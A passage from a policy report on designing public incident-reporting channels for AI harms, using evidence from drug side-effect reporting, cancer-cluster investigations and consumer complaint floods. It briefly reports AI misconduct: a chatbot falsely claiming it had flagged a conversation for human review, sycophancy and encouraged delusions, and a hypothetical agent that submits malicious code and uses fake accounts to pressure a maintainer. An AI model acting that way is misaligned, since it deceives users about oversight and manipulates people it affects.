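| Median words describing the reaction | 45 | 15 |
| At least one reaction the regulator classes as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Reaction led to a hospital stay | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Effect on the patient's life described (sample of 409 reports) | 47% | 12% |
| Median delay before reporting | 104 days | 28 days |

The scheme did not receive the flood of trivial complaints that some critics had feared. Patients reported fewer hospital stays and deaths, perhaps because very ill people and grieving families seldom fill in forms. They wrote more about confusion, panic, suicidal thoughts and sensations like electric shocks. Many also gave details that help establish whether the drug caused the reaction. In the sample, 61% of patients said the reaction came after they took the drug, 26% that it improved when they stopped, and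 7% that it returned when they started again.

Patients and professionals mostly reported different problems, and only 10.6% of drug-reaction pairs appeared in both sets of reports. The researchers also looked for statistical signals, which are pairs reported unusually often compared with the rest of the database. Professionals' reports alone produced 1,939 signals. Adding the patients' reports created 508 that neither group had produced alone, but 186 of the professionals' signals disappeared because the new reports changed the baseline for each comparison. Avery and colleagues suggest analysing the two groups' reports separately as well as together, which is possible only if the form records who is reporting.

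For serious reactions missing from the official product information, combining the data added 47 signals and removed eight. These signals are not confirmed side effects, and the study did not track whether the regulator acted on them. Some of the difference between the groups may also come from vocabulary, since a patient may write "seizure" where a doctor would name a particular spasm of the eyes.

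More than 60% of the patients' reports also lacked the information needed to calculate the delay, so the median of 104 days comes from a minority of them. About a fifth of the reports the researchers assessed for cause, from patients and professionals alike, had too little information, contradictory information or too much to sort out. The patients who reported were also unusual in knowing about the scheme, since only 8.5% of 2,028 adults in a 2009 telephone survey had heard of it.

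### Who reports faults in AI services

There is less evidence about AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. These people were "engineers and customers", but the paper doesn't give separate figures for the two groups, and many customers of a cloud service are businesses.

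The reason people caught so many faults is more relevant to home users than the figure itself. Monitors typically watch for things like a rising rate of failed requests, so they can miss a model that returns nonsense without an error message. Users often reported those cases. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% of faults. Some of this gap may close as monitoring improves, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

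False alarms made up 6.6% of the human reports and 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. This is encouraging, but somebody had presumably filtered many customer complaints before they became incident records, so the rate would probably be higher for unfiltered complaints. A customer can see that an answer is wrong without knowing which component produced it, and staff had to reassign 14.3% of human reports to another team. They reassigned about 9% of the monitors' alerts, which usually include the name of the failing service.

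### Seven design choices

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws lessons from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The first two columns of the table list the paper's seven dimensions and the main options for each. The third gives suggestions for a reporting channel for the public.

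| Dimension | Options | Suggestion for public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures; holding someone accountable | Both |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Anyone submits; the app's provider and an independent body receive |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | All three, sorted by staff |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss, harm | Near misses and harm |
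| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, with an anonymous option |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Depends on what staff find |

Few existing reporting systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable for them, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their own mistakes. Members of the public who complain about somebody else's product have less to fear, so one channel for their reports can plausibly serve both goals. Companies that want to disclose their own near misses may need a separate channel.

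Letting anyone report brings in facts that insiders lack. Wei and Heim cite an emergency department study in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and families also helped identify them. A second account of a known event can be useful too. In US records of aircraft hitting wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had already submitted. Open reporting also produces more duplicates and more reports to read. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends an easily accessible route for the public, with reports going to an independent body.

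The California report advises starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. This is good advice for compulsory reports, since a developer can pay a lawyer to interpret the definition. Parents can't be expected to do that, so for public reports it seems better to limit what staff must investigate than what people may submit. The form could still open with a question that redirects billing complaints. A hospital study that Wei and Heim cite suggests that excluding near misses would lose a lot of information. In that study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

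In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. For AI, the organisation closest to the user is usually the company behind the app. That company has the conversation on file, but it may also have to pay for the harm. A reporting button inside the app could offer to send a copy to an independent body, so that the report also reaches an organisation with no financial stake in it.

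That body could pass reports on to whichever agency was responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this, taking reports of ecological damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single point of contact. Cybersecurity reporting in the US is instead split among 22 federal agencies, which have at least 45 reporting requirements between them. Independence also matters within government, because a regulator may avoid inviting reports that could make it look bad, as Wei and Heim note.

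Requiring providers to offer a reporting route has precedent in China, which has made generative AI providers give users one since 2023. The form also needs to record what harm occurred, which some companies' existing forms do not.

The form should ask for a transcript, because staff can use it to check a complaint quickly, but it should not require one. Requiring one would exclude bystanders, relatives and anyone who deleted the conversation in distress.

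### Why aviation's protections suit pilots better

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for voluntary reporting. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use a report in enforcement, so a pilot can report mishearing an instruction without giving the regulator evidence to use against them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

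The Federal Railroad Administration set up a programme similar to the aviation one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and already keep much technical information to themselves. Related aviation programmes also depend on labour unions, which are rare at AI companies.

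A more basic difference is that pilots are often reporting themselves, while a chatbot user is usually reporting a company. If regulators could not use the user's report in enforcement, the company would benefit most. Removing the user's identity might also prevent staff from finding the conversation or asking the user what happened next.

Confidentiality is a better default. A small team would know who the reporter was, but the company and the public would not unless the reporter agreed. Some people, such as a nurse who pasted a patient's notes into a chatbot against hospital rules, will need full anonymity. The form should warn them that staff may be unable to follow up. It should also say whether a court could order the body to hand over reports, because promising more secrecy than the law allows would be a serious breach of trust.

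### A short form

Sidhu and colleagues propose a detailed template that separates what a system did from its suspected causes. It lets reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, which is better than forcing them to guess. However, the starred fields, presumably compulsory, include the reporter's full name, the model's name and version, and suspected contributing factors. A company could fill these in, but many members of the public would invent an answer or give up. They note that little work has been done on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report.

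A public form could keep the useful parts and ask seven questions:

| Question | Guidance for the reporter |
|---|---|
| 1. What happened? | Use your own words, in any language. One sentence is enough. Name the app or website if you know it. |
| 2. When did it happen? | Give an exact or rough date, or choose "don't know". Say whether it is still happening. |
| 3. What did you see, hear or read yourself? | Attach messages, screenshots or links if you have them. |
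| 4. What do you think was going on, and why? | Optional. Did the problem stop when the person stopped using the system? Did it come back? |
| 5. Who else was affected, or could be? | Say whether you know this or suspect it. You do not need to give names. |
| 6. May we ask the company to keep the records? | Choose "yes", "no" or "it is not my account". Letting our staff read the records is a separate choice. |
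| 7. How are you connected to this, and how can we reach you? | You may be the person harmed, a relative, a bystander or a professional. Contact details are optional. |

Staff who know the law and can question the developer should then add the legal category, the likely technical cause, the model version and the severity. They should be able to correct these entries later without changing the reporter's words.

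In the invented case of the girl who broke her wrist after a chatbot told her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, her parent saw the seizure and read the transcript, so both belong under question 3. The parent did not see her stop taking the tablets but believes her account, which belongs under question 4. Staff can then see that they should ask about the tablets, and the parent has not had to prove anything. Question 1 might also have helped the villagers of Modō, who could have described their dead cats as well as their mice.

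Question 6 is urgent because the company may delete its logs. If it deleted conversations after 90 days, a person who took as long to report as the typical Yellow Card patient would be two weeks too late. Keeping a record is much less intrusive than reading it, so the form should let people agree to have the record kept without agreeing to have it read.

### Relatives, people in crisis and bystanders

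A relative can describe what they saw and ask for the records to be kept, but doing so should not give them access to those records. The mother in Utah who complained about her son's delusions had good reason to worry about his conversations, but a controlling husband could tell a similar story to read his wife's. Staff should therefore not even confirm to a relative that an account exists, unless the user agrees or the law gives the relative that right.

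Non-native speakers need to be able to write in their own language. Staff can use machine translation if they keep the original, because a translator may replace an odd but important phrase with a more ordinary one. Coding a Yellow Card report could similarly change a patient's "electric shock sensation" to the vaguer medical term "paraesthesia". Native speakers struggle with forms too. When Avery and colleagues watched volunteers complete the online Yellow Card form, some had trouble with drop-down menus and medical terms, or lost what they had typed. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* describes a Canadian study, with only 15 participants, in which patients were unsure which symptoms came from a drug.

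People should also be able to report by telephone. In the 2009 British survey, people over 65 gave online reporting a median convenience score of 1 out of 10, and telephone reporting a median of 8. Older people are more used to the internet now, but a telephone line also helps people who cannot read well or are too upset to type.

The page should list emergency contacts for people in crisis before the first question and say how soon someone will read the form. It should save unfinished answers and accept a single sentence, since the reporter or a relative can add details later. It should also let people report without using a chatbot, since some may have just had a breakdown after talking to one.

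Bystanders may not know which AI system was involved, or that one was involved at all. For example, a software project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, might not realize that an AI agent submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure them.

The maintainer might see only a suspicious change and several strangers urging them to accept it. Under question 3, the maintainer could list the account names and attach the code and messages with their times. Under question 4, the maintainer could explain the suspicion that one person or program controlled all the accounts, and under question 5, name other projects that the same accounts had approached. The maintainer could not consent to releasing logs from someone else's account, but staff could ask AI developers to search for activity matching those names and times and to keep whatever they found.

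A form that required the name of an AI system would reject this report. Without that requirement, staff will receive many reports about ordinary human hackers. Staff can forward these to the operators of the website that hosts the code, who should be told about an attack whether a human or an AI carried it out.

### Privacy and malicious reports

A transcript may reveal a diagnosis, an affair or a friend's secrets. The form should ask for the relevant messages and enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them, and let people black out names. It should say who will read the material and when staff will delete it. Removing names gives limited protection because attackers can sometimes identify people from disguised data, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

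Some reports will be malicious. A competitor could use a language model to write hundreds of plausible complaints in an afternoon, and screenshots are easy to fake. Critics of patient reporting had a similar but milder worry, that campaign groups would distort the search for new side effects. Demanding identity documents would stop some fakes, but fear of being identified is already one of the main reasons people do not report.

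It would be less damaging to limit how many reports one contact can send, keep them private until staff have reviewed them, and ask the company whether the alleged conversation exists. The company also has a reason to dispute the record, so its answer should not be final, and reporters should keep their own copy. Staff should treat honest mistakes differently from deliberate fraud. One Yellow Card reporter told interviewers that people were reluctant to report side effects "just in case they're not believed", and a stern warning about false statements would make them more reluctant.

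### False confirmations from chatbots

ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it had marked his conversation for human review, which it could not do. Developers should test whether their chatbots make false claims like this, and put a fixed reporting button outside the conversation, where the model cannot alter it.

The body that receives the report should issue the receipt. A chatbot can invent a reference number, so a number is useful only if the reporter can check it on the body's website or by phone. If a company builds a chatbot that can submit reports, the chatbot should show the user the exact text before sending it, and the confirmation should still come from the body, by email or text message if the user has given an address or number.

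The form could also ask whether a chatbot said it had already reported the problem, and when. Staff would record such a statement as a second incident, and it might explain why the reporter waited so long.

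## Sorting single reports without judging the reporter

An open form will bring in many reports that lead nowhere, as health departments know from decades of investigating suspected cancer clusters. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 state and federal investigations from 1990 to 2011, which covered 567 concerns about particular cancers or cancer in general. Investigators confirmed an excess of cancer for 72 of these concerns, or 13%. They linked three to a suspected exposure and found a clear cause for only one.

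The cluster with a clear cause was around Charleston, South Carolina, where asbestos had caused cancers of the lining of the lungs. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, and doctors already knew that shipyard workers faced this risk. The other two links were less certain. One involved the childhood leukaemia at Woburn, and the other was in Toms River, New Jersey, where investigators found an association between pollution and leukaemia in girls but not in boys.

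These cases had already passed some screening. US health agencies received perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries about disease clusters a year, and most ended with the first phone call. A rare exception can matter a great deal, even though an official could reasonably conclude that nearly every alarm is a waste of time. The CDC found no clear cause for any of the 108 cancer clusters it investigated from 1961 to 1982, but in the early 1980s it did find one for a cluster of Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer that proved to be a sign of AIDS.

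Goodman and colleagues also left out workplace clusters and investigations that began with known pollution, where a cause is probably easier to find. Someone who counts cancer cases on a street often can't say what caused them, while someone who reports a chatbot's dangerous answer identifies a suspected cause and may have the transcript. The 13% figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI reports.

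### Why an unconfirmed cluster is not a disproved one

In most states, Goodman and colleagues counted an excess as confirmed only if it was statistically significant for the cancer and the group that had prompted the concern. About half the concerns were about cancer in general, and for those a significant excess of a single type did not count. This is a sensible precaution against chance findings, since a county-by-county analysis of 85 cancers in Minnesota produced 1,500 statistically significant excesses. But it may also have left some real excesses unconfirmed.

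Many of the populations were also small. In a town with three expected cases, a study would detect a real doubling of the risk only about one time in four. If all 567 concerns had reflected a real doubling in a town that size, investigators would have confirmed only about 145.

A negative result from such a town is weak evidence. Suppose that before the study there was a 10% chance that the risk had doubled. The study will find no significant excess 74% of the time if the risk has doubled, and 99% of the time if it is normal. A negative result therefore lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%. In a city with 300 expected cases, it would lower the probability almost to zero.

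Some investigations could not have found a cause, because nobody had measured people's exposure or because looking for causes was not the agency's job. Ending them may have been right, but the agency should record the concern as "unresolved" rather than "unfounded".

Goodman and colleagues conclude that spending more on the same methods is unlikely to reveal new causes of cancer. They have good evidence for this, since states with the resources for deeper investigations were no more likely to reach a definite answer. However, *Cancer Cluster Investigations* points out that finding a cause may not be the only purpose of an investigation. People who sort AI reports usually face the narrower question of whether a product is doing something dangerous that its maker could stop.

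### When a report is worth checking

Suppose that checking a report costs C and that, if the report is true, checking would avert a loss of L. If p is the probability that the report is true, checking averts a loss of p × L on average. It is worth the cost when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / L

L is usually smaller than the total harm, because a check can't undo what has already happened and may find a problem that nobody can fix. C includes more than staff time. For example, the chromosome study at Love Canal also badly frightened residents.

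In an invented example, a member of the public reports that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice about a medicine. Checking the report would cost $1,000 in staff time and would avert $20,000 of harm if the report is true, so the threshold for checking is a 5% chance that it is true. Judging from past experience, 0.5% of reports like this are true. But this one includes detailed, dated messages, which are 20 times as likely to appear in a true report as in a false one.

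Of every 10,000 such reports, 50 are true and 9,950 are false. If 80% of the true reports and 4% of the false ones include messages like these, that makes 438 reports, of which 40 are true and 398 are false. This report therefore has about a 9% chance (40 in 438) of being true, so staff should check it.

Now suppose the reader notices that the reporter has no qualifications and was recently in a psychiatric hospital. The reader decides the reporter could easily have misunderstood or invented the messages, and treats them as only twice as likely if the report is true as if it is false. That makes 40 true reports and 3,980 false ones, a probability of about 1%, and the reader closes the case. Nothing else in the calculation has changed, so the case was closed only because of the reader's doubts about the reporter. Even milder doubts would have closed it. If the reader had treated the messages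 as ten times as likely instead of 20, the probability would have been 4.8%, just below the threshold.

Giving a report less weight is sometimes justified, for instance if the reporter has faked messages before. But a person's record on one subject may be a poor guide to their reliability on another. Allan Brooks sent a false warning about encryption shortly before he made a sound complaint about ChatGPT.

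The discount changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the two estimates. The table applies the same estimates, 9% and 1%, to different checks, again with invented figures.

| Check | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | Worth checking at 9%? | Worth checking at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the conversation | $50 | $20,000 | 0.25% | Yes | Yes |
| Staff inquiry | $1,000 | $20,000 | 5% | Yes | No |
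| Outside investigation | $50,000 | $250,000 | 20% | No | No |
| Outside investigation, many lives at risk | $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |

If a check is cheap or the danger is very great, even a reader prejudiced against the reporter should see that the report is worth checking. Anne Anderson's request for a water test at Woburn met both conditions. An expensive investigation of a moderate harm can wait until a cheaper check suggests that the harm is more likely.

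The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows p precisely. Staff can estimate how many reports are true only from the ones they have checked, so an agency that checks very few will confirm very few and may conclude that true reports are rare. Putting a price on an injury is also hard. Rough figures will do if staff write them down, because a colleague can then challenge them. Reports that fall below the threshold should stay on file, since they may count for more once similar ones arrive.

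### A triage procedure

Staff can judge how bad a harm would be, and how cheaply they could check it, without deciding whether they believe the reporter. They should do that first:

1. Software hides the reporter's name, occupation and previous reports from the first reader.
2. The first reader assumes for the moment that the report is true, and scores its severity, reversibility and checkability.
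3. Staff run the cheapest test that could settle an important point.
4. Staff then look at who the reporter is, and write down a reason if this changes their view.
5. A severe report stays open unless a second reader, who has not seen the first reader's decision, also wants to close it.
6. If nobody has recorded a decision by the deadline, the system sends the report to someone more senior.

The scores can be simple:

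| | Low priority | Medium priority | High priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Annoyance or small loss | Injury, serious distress or large loss | Death, or serious harm to many people |
| Reversibility | The harm has stopped and someone can put it right | The harm continues but someone could stop it | The harm is permanent or spreading |
| Checkability | No known way to check | Days of work | Minutes of work |

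Staff should not close a report solely because it scores low for checkability. They should handle reports that are easier to check first, unless the low-scoring one describes a severe danger.

The first reader should see what the reporter knows, even when the reporter's status is hidden. If a nurse saw a patient take the wrong dose, the first reader needs to know that somebody saw it, but not yet that the witness was a nurse. Oregon's health department asks people who report a suspected cancer cluster how many people are ill, their ages and sexes, which cancers they have, when and where the cases occurred, and what exposures worry the caller. It also asks for the caller's affiliation, the only one of these answers that a first reader could easily do without. Some reports will reveal the writer's identity even with the affiliation hidden.

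In the invented case of the girl with epilepsy, the easiest useful test is to ask the company whether the conversation exists and contains the advice to stop taking the medicine. If the company confirms both, the parent's credibility no longer matters on that point. Staff could also ask the chatbot the question from that conversation. A dangerous answer would support the report, but a safe one would be only weak evidence against it, because a chatbot's answers vary and the company may have changed the model since.

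The second reader is useful only if the two readers make different mistakes. If each wrongly closes 20% of true severe reports, and their errors are independent, both will close only 4%. If they share a prejudice, the figure could be close to 20%. Choosing a second reader from a different profession or office would help.

### Evidence from hospitals and complaint offices

Scoring severity first most closely resembles triage in emergency departments, where nurses decide who can wait before anyone has made a diagnosis. Studies have generally found that established triage scales identify urgent patients moderately well, but with large differences between hospitals. Someone reading a report may do worse, since a nurse can see the patient and take a pulse.

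Coders using the Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool rate the severity of each problem a patient describes in a written complaint. Trained coders have agreed with each other reasonably well, but this does not prove that hospitals using the tool miss fewer warnings.

Some evidence about deadlines comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that forwards complaints to banks, lenders and credit reporting agencies. Companies have 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if they need longer. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that they met the deadline for 99.6% of complaints in 2025, but missed it for 31% of those about student loans. Prompt replies may not be helpful, and companies closed 53% of complaints with only an explanation. An office can also make delays look shorter by redefining them. The CFPB has decided to count a complaint as backlogged only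 after 30 days, which may help staff set priorities but also shrinks the reported backlog.

The other steps have less support. Experiments with hiding names in job applications and academic peer review have had mixed results. No published trial appears to have tested hidden identities, compulsory second readers or automatic escalation on AI incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to classify incidents, which makes it hard to compare one organisation's triage with another's. An agency could run its own trial by sending a random half of its reports through the new procedure and comparing how many true reports it missed in each half.

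### Complaint floods

A careful procedure helps little if staff have no time to follow it. Complaints to the CFPB rose from 1,657,600 in 2023 to 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026) reported in May that the year was on course to set another record.

Credit reports were the subject of 88% of the complaints in 2025. In its annual report, the CFPB notes that the increase coincides with the spread of language models and AI agents, and it accuses "bad actors" of using them to flood the system. The bureau later also blamed credit-repair companies, social media influencers and businesses that dispute accurate information, in a statement that Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) dates to 24 June. The bureau has not measured AI's share. Complaints nearly tripled between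 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

Many of the extra complaints also seem to have been about real problems. The three national credit reporting agencies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with a remedy other than money, such as correcting a record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The comparison is rough because companies have defined that category differently. WTOP points out that payments to consumers rose by only 12% while complaints rose by 108%, but payments are a poor measure of complaints about credit reports because people usually want a correction.

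Companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, or roughly 8% of those they received. One credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of these. It probably used the label more freely than its competitors, though it may have attracted nearly all the fraud. An office that sorts AI reports should therefore be cautious when a developer says a report is fake.

The CFPB responded mainly by making complaints harder to file. Since February 2026 it has warned people to dispute an error with the credit reporting agency before they complain. It has also begun requiring people who create accounts to verify an email address and mobile phone number. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its press release *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that people must also agree to "onerous and legally dubious statements" about their eligibility. In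 National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, one critic warns that a limit on complaints per phone number would hurt poor households that share a phone. A limit per internet address would affect people using libraries, shelters and legal aid offices.

The same objection applies to a strict limit on AI incident reports from one contact. Staff could instead give all the reports from that contact to one reader, who could spot copies quickly without rejecting a report from the fifth resident to use a shelter's shared contact.

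In August the CFPB said it would also stop publishing consumers' descriptions of what happened. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reports that the bureau worried the descriptions were one-sided. They are one-sided, but so is a company's claim that a complaint is fraudulent. Without the descriptions, outsiders will find it harder to notice a new problem.

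Other public bodies have had similar surges. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources attributed a change in demand to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith. The researchers cannot tell how much of the change AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. They expect barriers such as fees to stop most floods quickly, but warn that these disproportionately deter poor people and those less comfortable with computers.

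Schmitz and colleagues distinguish between an increase in the number of submissions and an increase in their length. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, and limiting the number of letters would not have helped. An AI incident form could ask for a short account first and keep everything else as an attachment.

Open-source software projects, which often depend on volunteers, have had this problem with security reports. The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5% had identified a real flaw. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. This removed a reason to send bad reports without making good ones harder to send, though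 some skilled researchers may have lost interest too. Reports made with AI were not all worthless, since one researcher used AI tools in 2025 to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl.

An AI incident office should therefore avoid paying for each report. If it still receives more reports than it can check, it should rank them by how much loss an hour of checking would prevent. In the invented example, a ten-minute look at the transcript has a 1% chance of preventing a $20,000 loss, which makes it worth $1,200 an hour. A two-day inquiry has a 9% chance of preventing the same loss, which makes it worth about $110 an hour. The office should do the quick check first, even though that report is less likely to be true.

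### Automated triage

Software can handle very large numbers of complaints. Of the complaints the CFPB forwarded to companies in 2025, 97% went out within a day, many of them automatically. By March 2026, only 0.03% of all 2025 complaints were still waiting for the bureau to act. But forwarding a complaint to the right company is much easier than judging whether it is urgent or true.

Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually for a single step. Brazil, for example, used them to detect fake medical certificates. *Generative complaints* predicts that AI will help British ombudsmen process complaints, but reports serious doubts about whether automated decisions would be accurate and whether the public would accept them.

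The software may penalise unpolished writing. If a developer trains it on past decisions, it will learn whatever prejudices the staff had. Writing style can also affect the output of general-purpose language models. In 2025 Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered patients' messages by adding typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic wording, without changing the medical facts. Language models then advised patients to manage the problem at home about 7 to 9% more often. A frightened parent writing in a second language could easily produce a message like that, though newer models may handle it better.

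Filtering out text that looks AI-written would create a similar problem. Early detectors often mistook the work of non-native English speakers for AI writing. Many honest people also use chatbots because they find formal complaints hard to write. Fluent writing used to be weak evidence that someone had put effort into a report, but anyone can now produce it in seconds. Staff should not count fluency for or against a report, and should look for details they can check.

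A filter's mistakes can also be hard to detect. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports, of which 50 are true, and its software passes 1,000 to staff, including 45 of the true ones. Staff have 90% less to read, but the other five true reports are among the 9,000 that the software held back. If staff read 100 of those at random, they would have only about a one in 18 chance of finding any of the five, so they could easily conclude that the filter misses nothing.

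Software should have more freedom to raise a report's priority than to lower it. It can translate, pick out dates and product names, group near-identical reports and suggest a severity score, but a person should decide whether to close a severe report. Before using the software, staff should test it on several versions of the same report, such as one in formal English, one in short misspelled sentences and one machine-translated from another language. If the scores differ, they depend partly on the writing, and staff should not use the software to rank reports until its developer has fixed that.

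## Combining many weak reports into evidence

Several reports can together justify an inquiry even if each is too weak to justify one alone. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a new version of a chatbot encourages delusions, and that each complaint about a delusion is twice as likely to arrive if it does. One complaint raises the chance to about 1%. Ten independent complaints multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 84%. But if nine of the ten people copied a story they had read online, the ten complaints count as only one, and the chance is still about 1%.

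Collecting more reports reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the reports share, such as the bias that flushing taps before sampling introduced in Flint.

Some harms are also serious only when added together. At the peak of one episode, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 fake images an hour of people who had not consented. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) estimates that each image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, and the whole pattern a 4 or 5. California's SB 53 has no provision for adding such cases together, but EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

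### Pooling reports about one system

Jessica Dai and three colleagues at the University of California propose a way to turn many weak reports into evidence in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People report their own experiences with one system, and an administrator pools the reports over time. The administrator decides in advance which patterns will lead to which actions. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital collects reports about an AI medical scribe. If the scribe repeatedly makes errors in visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital tells the scribe's developer and gives maternity staff temporary rules for using it.

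The AI Incident Database differs in that its entries are mostly separate news events involving any AI system. Counting them mainly shows what people chose to publicise. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) analysed 336 public reports about AI agents and found that the type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and in how independently the agents acted. It warns against using such reports to estimate how often agents fail in use.

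Collecting individual complaints is not enough either. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from patterns in the CFPB's database as a whole, although academics have found worrying trends in the same complaints. By contrast, US health agencies continually check the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several this way.

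Social media can pool reports informally. In April 2025, likes and reposts on Twitter made it obvious that many people had noticed ChatGPT's flattery. Stories of delusions appeared on Reddit at about the same time, mostly as long personal accounts. Dai and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason OpenAI acted decisively only on the flattery, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

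### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators have pooled reports of suspected side effects for decades, usually without knowing how many people took each medicine. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that their databases therefore cannot give the true rates of these effects. Instead, regulators use *disproportionality analysis*, which compares a condition's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs.

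The same calculation works for versions of an AI model. In this invented example, an office has received 21,000 reports:

| | Mention delusions | Other complaints | Total | Share mentioning delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| All other versions | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is 3.0% divided by 0.5%, or 6. If delusion reports made up the same share of all reports for the new version as for the others, the office would expect five of them instead of 30.

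The usual thresholds come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which used Britain's Yellow Card reports. The paper required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if there were no association. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time, and the value in the example is about 97. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan, uses the same thresholds but adds a correction for testing many combinations.

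With small numbers, one report can decide the result. If the new version had 200 reports and three mentioned delusions, the ratio would be 3 but chi-squared would be 3.9, just too low. If one more of the 200 had mentioned delusions, the ratio would be 4 and chi-squared about 8.7.

The thresholds produce a list of possible side effects to investigate, not proven ones. For 15 newly marketed drugs, Evans and colleagues found 481 signals. About 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17% needed further evaluation. Some reports about AI products will likewise reflect problems that users already had. A companion app may attract lonely people, for example, so a high share of reports about loneliness would not show that the app caused it.

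The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested whether a similar rule could have given earlier warnings. The rule required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. In the chatbot example, the interval is about 4.0 to 9.0. Of 405 important side effects that regulators had added to product information, the rule would have caught 217 (54%) earlier, by an average of nearly two and a half years. It would have caught 79 later and missed 109 during the study period. Staff would have had to assess about seven signals for each early warning. That seems a reasonable amount of work for two years' notice of a serious side effect, but the rule missed too many side effects to replace other methods.

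The right thresholds depend on how many signals staff can investigate. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that very low thresholds take time away from real signals, while very high ones delay or prevent their discovery. It favors limiting false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a drug that raises a risk only modestly may never produce a high ratio. It also recommends a list of events that reviewers should see regardless of the statistics. An AI office could put deaths on its list, so that staff would review the first death without waiting for two more reports.

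### What a ratio of 6 does not show

The ratio does not mean that users of the new version are six times as likely to have delusions. Suppose the other versions have 100 million users, and so one delusion report per million. The new version's rate depends on how many people use it:

| Users of the new version | Delusion reports per million users | Compared with other versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | Six times as many |
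| 30 million | 1 | The same |
| 60 million | 0.5 | Half as many |

In the last row, delusions are a large share of the complaints only because people complain so little about anything else. The ratio of 6 matches the difference in delusion reports per user only if people complain about every version at the same overall rate.

The ratio can also hide a problem. If an outage brought 9,000 more complaints about the new version, delusions would fall to 0.3% of its reports and the ratio to 0.6, even though the number of delusion reports hadn't changed. The comparison group may also have the same fault. Comparing ChatGPT's April 2025 update with the March version could easily have missed delusions that both versions encouraged. It would be better to compare each version with several others, including other companies' products, and to exclude outage complaints from the totals.

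### Testing while reports keep arriving

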